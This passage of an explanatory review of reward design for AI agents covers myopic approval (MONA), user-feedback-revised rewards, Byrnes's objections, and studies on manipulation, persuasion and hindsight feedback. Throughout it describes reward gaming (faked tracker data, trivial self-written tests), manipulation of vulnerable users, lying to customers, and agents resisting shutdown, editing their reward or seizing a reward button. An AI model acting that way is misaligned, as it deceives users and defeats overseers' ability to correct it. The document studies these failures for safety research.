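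Results can still influence approval indirectly when an overseer only predicts them. Filan observes that an overseer won't approve of preparing a trick if they don't foresee that it will pay off, or if they foresee the trick and recognise it as bad. The danger arises when the overseer correctly expects a good result but doesn't understand how it will come about. For example, an agent might propose a corporate structure, and the overseer might expect it to be profitable without seeing that the profits depend on something shady.

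Filan also recalls a related objection by the researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an agent writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because he expects the finished book to sell well. He doesn't notice that the book is turning into propaganda for AI. Each paragraph could earn approval this way, so short-sighted training would reinforce the whole plan.

Lindner accepts that such a plan could score well under MONA but thinks training is unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to approve the first steps before the agent had learned the rest, and preparations for a trick tend to look odd. This argument is plausible for blocking a camera but less convincing for the book, because its opening paragraph could look ordinary. The overseer's best protection is to ask *how* an action will lead to a good result, not only whether it will.

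Overseers who never learn the results of an action can't correct their mistaken predictions about it. If they give feedback after seeing the results, they can correct these mistakes, but the agent then has a reason to influence the results they see.

### Approval from a trained model

The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox came from an expert that the team computed with the correct reward. A real designer doesn't have such an expert and would probably train a model to predict approval from examples. Heath tested this approach in the same grid world in March 2026.

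He trained two simple classifiers on examples of situations and actions. One predicted the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it was gaming the reward. An action's approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 70% chance of being part of intended behaviour and a 20% chance of being part of gaming would get 0.5.

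In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never gamed the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. In the remaining cases, it mostly failed at the task.

Some of the gap of 88 percentage points, perhaps most of it, may exist because Heath's agent had barely started to learn. His run had 1,536 training steps, while the original runs with perfect approval had about a million, roughly 650 times as many. He also changed the network and the way training scaled the rewards, and most of his settings had only one run each, so the gap can't be attributed to imperfect foresight alone.

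The absence of gaming is weak evidence for the same reason. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that usually fails to push in one has little chance to attempt the trick. With more training, it might learn to do the job properly or to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Heath proposes running the learned approval for as long as the original experiments. Running perfect approval for only 1,536 steps would take less compute and would show how much of the gap comes from the short training.

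Heath's method also needs examples that someone has labelled as gaming. Labelling them is easy in a grid world with one known trick. But MONA is attractive mainly because it can remove the incentive for tricks that nobody has recognised, and a classifier trained on known tricks may not give those a low score.

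## Letting user feedback revise the outcome measure

Designers usually fix an outcome measure before training and correct it only when they notice a problem. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes letting users correct the measure as they use the system. The system would optimise measured results such as heart rate or exam marks, and users' satisfaction would determine which results counted. Approval would therefore shape how the outcome score is calculated, whereas in a weighted sum it adds to that score, and in a gate it counts only after the outcome measure has been met.

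### Two levels of optimisation

Silver and Sutton describe the idea in words. A simple way to write it down uses a weighted sum of measured signals:

$$\text{lower level:}\quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k w_k\, M_k(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{upper level:}\quad \max_{w}\; S(\pi_w)$$

*M<sub>k</sub>*(*π*) is the average value of signal *k* under policy *π*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight, and *S* is how satisfied users are with the resulting policy. The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights. The upper level tries different weights and keeps the ones that satisfy users most. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from the user's goal, the measurements and the feedback, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways.

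Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and a wearable tracker records her resting heart rate and sleep. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. A lower resting heart rate gets a higher score.

| Plan | Heart-rate score | Sleep score | Satisfaction after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training every day | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Moderate training and a regular bedtime | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
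| Mostly rest | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If only heart rate counts, the assistant chooses hard training. When the user complains that she is exhausted, the upper level moves some of the weight to sleep. The assistant chooses the moderate plan while the weight on heart rate is between 0.2 and 0.625. The user has given only a few ratings, while the tracker has supplied thousands of readings. This is why Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning.

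In a podcast interview in April 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out to Silver that a system that simply minimised her resting heart rate would do best by getting it to zero. Silver answered that people would give feedback, for example by saying that they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would change its mix of measures. Feedback can correct the system when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to complain, but not in Fry's example, because the user can't give feedback once her heart has stopped.

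Feedback can also remove a measure that was working. In another of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user wants to learn Spanish and the reward is her exam results. If her marks are poor, she may be happier with an assistant that counts completed lessons instead. The upper level would then learn to drop the exam, because in the two-level scheme her approval ultimately determines the measure. A gate would prevent this because the exam would limit how much her approval could count.

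### Why judging in advance limits discovery

Silver and Sutton mainly object that current training relies on *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate, so its performance usually hits what they call an "impenetrable ceiling". They suggest that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments and observing the results, and more ratings from the same experts would not have helped.

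Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton object to human judgement only when it comes before the result. They accept a person's report that a cake was tasty or that a headache still hurts, because that person has experienced the result, but they consider an expert's opinion of the recipe prejudgement. By this standard, the monthly satisfaction rating in the fitness example is a good signal and a thumbs-up on the training plan is a poor one.

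"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is surely right that relying on human judgement puts a ceiling on an AI's performance, but the ceiling may be higher than the paper suggests, since people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Its best examples also come from board games and formal proofs, where the reward is very hard to game, whereas a fitness tracker is much easier to fool than a proof checker.

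### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) is about agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Byrnes was less worried about the language models of the time, which had learned most of their behaviour from human writing.

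His first concern is proxy gaming, which he calls *specification gaming*. An assistant rewarded for the user's step count could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and stop her from switching the assistant off. One rewarded for her Spanish exam results five years from now could bribe or threaten the examiner.

Changing the weights doesn't help when a trick scores well on every signal. Suppose the fitness assistant learns to fake the tracker's data, which gives it a score of 1 for both heart rate and sleep. Faking then earns a total of 1 under any weights the upper level tries, while no honest plan can earn more than 0.9, so the assistant will still fake the data. Byrnes uses the phrase "100-dimensional snake pit" for an imagined reward with 100 adjustable weights, where every setting leads to dangerous behaviour.

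A designer could add a signal that detects faked data, but the assistant might then find a trick that the new signal misses. The designer could also put the user's feedback directly into the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that human feedback could be seen as the system's single overall objective. Byrnes replies that the system could then get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing people so that they give it.

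His second concern is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations. The agents Byrnes has in mind choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be badly wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. Normally the agent tries the plan, receives a disappointing reward and corrects the estimate. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward, the correction comes too late.

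Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because of what they have learned about addiction, even though their brains would find the drug highly rewarding. Refusing is good for them, but an agent that avoids the reward in this way is a problem for a designer who was relying on that reward to shape the agent's goals.

Developers currently deal with both problems by training a system, watching what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like what they see. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time. It would stop working, perhaps suddenly, once a system could foresee that its developers might correct it, and could plan to stop them.

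Plenty of experimental evidence supports his argument about gaming, including the coding agents that wrote trivial tests for themselves. His argument about agents that outwit their developers is a forecast based on how such algorithms work.

### Replies to Byrnes

In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, one commenter says that ordinary human feedback would fix the problems in his examples. An assistant that made its user miserable would get bad feedback long before it was powerful enough to force her to do anything, and would learn to stop making her miserable. The commenter thinks the more serious danger is that a system will learn the wrong goal from good feedback. Byrnes answers that a capable learner goes beyond its early lessons, as when a chess program first learns that losing its queen is bad and later learns when to sacrifice it.

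Another commenter suggests that gaming might hold back AI progress until someone solves it. If AI systems doing research kept producing papers that looked good but were wrong, their developers would have to find a real solution before the systems could become much more capable. Byrnes thinks developers could easily get round this by giving a person a reward button and telling her not to press it until she is sure she won't regret it. For example, she could ask the system to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after waiting and checking that the money was really there.

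The button would make gaming much less of an obstacle to profit, but Byrnes doesn't think it would make AI systems safe. It wouldn't produce reliable alignment research, because people can believe a bad argument about alignment for years without regretting it. A sufficiently capable system could also seize the button. The commenter is more optimistic, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

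A third reply is that developers will have time to improve the method before AI systems can do irreversible damage. One commenter points out that this depends on the order of events. In the worst case, the fixes work long enough for people to automate AI research but fail before anyone can automate alignment research. Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, but he complains that nobody has found it and that companies can make a great deal of money without it in the meantime.

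The first reply seems right about forced exercise, because users complain about harm they can feel. It is weaker against faked data, because a user who sees her numbers improve every week may be delighted. Feedback corrects only the failures that leave people dissatisfied, and a system can influence how satisfied they are.

### Raising satisfaction by changing the user

A fitness assistant can make its user more satisfied by improving her health, by persuading her that her health has improved, or by persuading her to expect less. The user feedback at the upper level doesn't distinguish between these. The flattering GPT-4o update had already shown that training on users' ratings can make a model behave worse.

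In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked conversations with 20 random users would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would be manipulated.

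In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, which involved distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

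This is a correlation, and the tool measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may simply like handing decisions over. Still, user satisfaction would be a poor guide in the conversations where a correction mattered most.

A system could change what its users think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of skilled human persuaders. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. The AI models still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the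 average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The team also found that people who talked to the AI about the charity found it more empathetic and more enjoyable than the fundraisers. In the opinion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. An assistant that invents facts would therefore lose little in satisfaction ratings.

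The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. When the team limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The effects also faded. Among people the team contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A large field experiment found much less persuasion in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. In a smaller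 test, the team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view.

| What the chatbot did | Change in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |
| Favoured social media when people had been asked to discuss it | 0.17 |
| Slipped in arguments about basic income over eight weeks | 0.03 |

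On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hints moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of the group. But people who were likely to hear more of the arguments were no more persuaded, so passing remarks also seem to persuade only weakly.

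People who received hints were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they trusted it as much as other users did. An upper level based on satisfaction would have penalised the chatbot for this. It would probably also have favoured hints over open argument, because hints scored 0.41 standard deviations higher when Velez and colleagues rated both with a reward model.

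These results are reassuring about a company that wants to slip politics into unrelated conversations, but less so about a fitness assistant, which talks to its user about her fitness every day. The social media test is probably the closer comparison, and there a single slanted conversation had about five times the effect of eight weeks of hints. The chatbot in the main experiment was also told to be subtle, whereas training on satisfaction would reinforce whatever raised satisfaction, subtle or not.

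### Asking for feedback after the results are known

A rating given straight after a conversation partly reflects what the user expects to happen, and the system can influence what she expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare this with a rating given once she knows the result. In simplified form:

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

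Here *s* is the outcome, *U*(*s*) is how good that outcome is for the user, *b* is what she believes after the conversation, and *P* is the actual probability of each outcome. A misleading reply can change *b* but not *P*.

For example, a customer wants an 8K television, but the shop has none. In the team's scoring, buying nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable television is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1. If the chatbot lies and leaves her 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K, her expected benefit is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie. Once she has the television at home, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0, so hindsight ratings favour the truth.

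Making people live with bad purchases to train a chatbot would be slow and unkind, so Liang and colleagues simulated the results. A language model played the customer, a simulation showed her whether the purchase met her needs, and she then chose which of two conversations she preferred. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about how a purchase will turn out, since its replies don't affect the simulated result for each product.

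The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to shop for an item that met a particular requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

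A developer who looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. With the first chatbot, satisfaction before the result did not correlate significantly with the actual benefit.

This is strong evidence for an easy case. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten chatbot answers, and people found out within minutes whether the product was suitable. Learning whether a fitness plan worked takes months, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture a long chain of causes.

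Rewarding the system after real results arrive also gives it a reason to influence what the user sees in the meantime, a problem MONA was designed to avoid. Waiting does not help if the system has changed what she wants, because she will judge the result by the standards she has by then. The fading effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a delay of several months would remove most of the influence of one conversation, but an assistant she talks to every day could keep renewing it.

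### Optimising for long-term well-being

Two papers argue for looking much further ahead. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, using signals such as reduced regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean relying on people's immediate preferences and neglecting what happens later. They review possible long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives.

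Both papers rely on other researchers' data for their claims about harm. Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off, and another in which flattering models made people more dependent and less considerate of others. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose when they started using AI but whose expertise then gradually declined. They offer less evidence for their warnings about society as a whole, such as that chatbots will weaken collective memory. Both papers argue for the central proposal, that training for long-term well-being would produce better assistants, but neither shows it experimentally.

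One obstacle is working out which of an assistant's many actions led to a distant result, which Anderson and colleagues call a credit-assignment problem. Suppose a helpful message raises users' satisfaction ratings three months later by 0.01 on average, while other things in their lives give those ratings a standard deviation of 1. A developer would need about 157,000 users who got the message and as many who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the message raised an immediate rating with the same standard deviation by 0.1, about 1,570 users in each group would be enough. Training therefore tends to follow the immediate rating, even when everyone agrees that the later rating matters more.

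Silver and Sutton's two levels offer a partial solution. Late ratings are too scarce to train the assistant on every message, but they could help a developer choose which quick measurements to use. If sleep this week predicts satisfaction in three months and praise for the assistant doesn't, the reward should count sleep.

Companies that run recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, have already tried something similar. Denton and colleagues describe how these companies found that clicks and likes were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests and began to optimise for long-term value. But most of them measured that value by whether people kept coming back, and people also return to things they wish they could give up.

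Both papers also raise concerns about paternalism, since a system that aims at a user's long-term good may override what she wants now. Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks things through with her, or a coach that challenges her. A coach would have to explain its objections, and she could overrule it. If the Spanish learner chose a coach at the start, the exam would stay in the reward after a few bad marks and a low rating, unless she explicitly decided to remove it.
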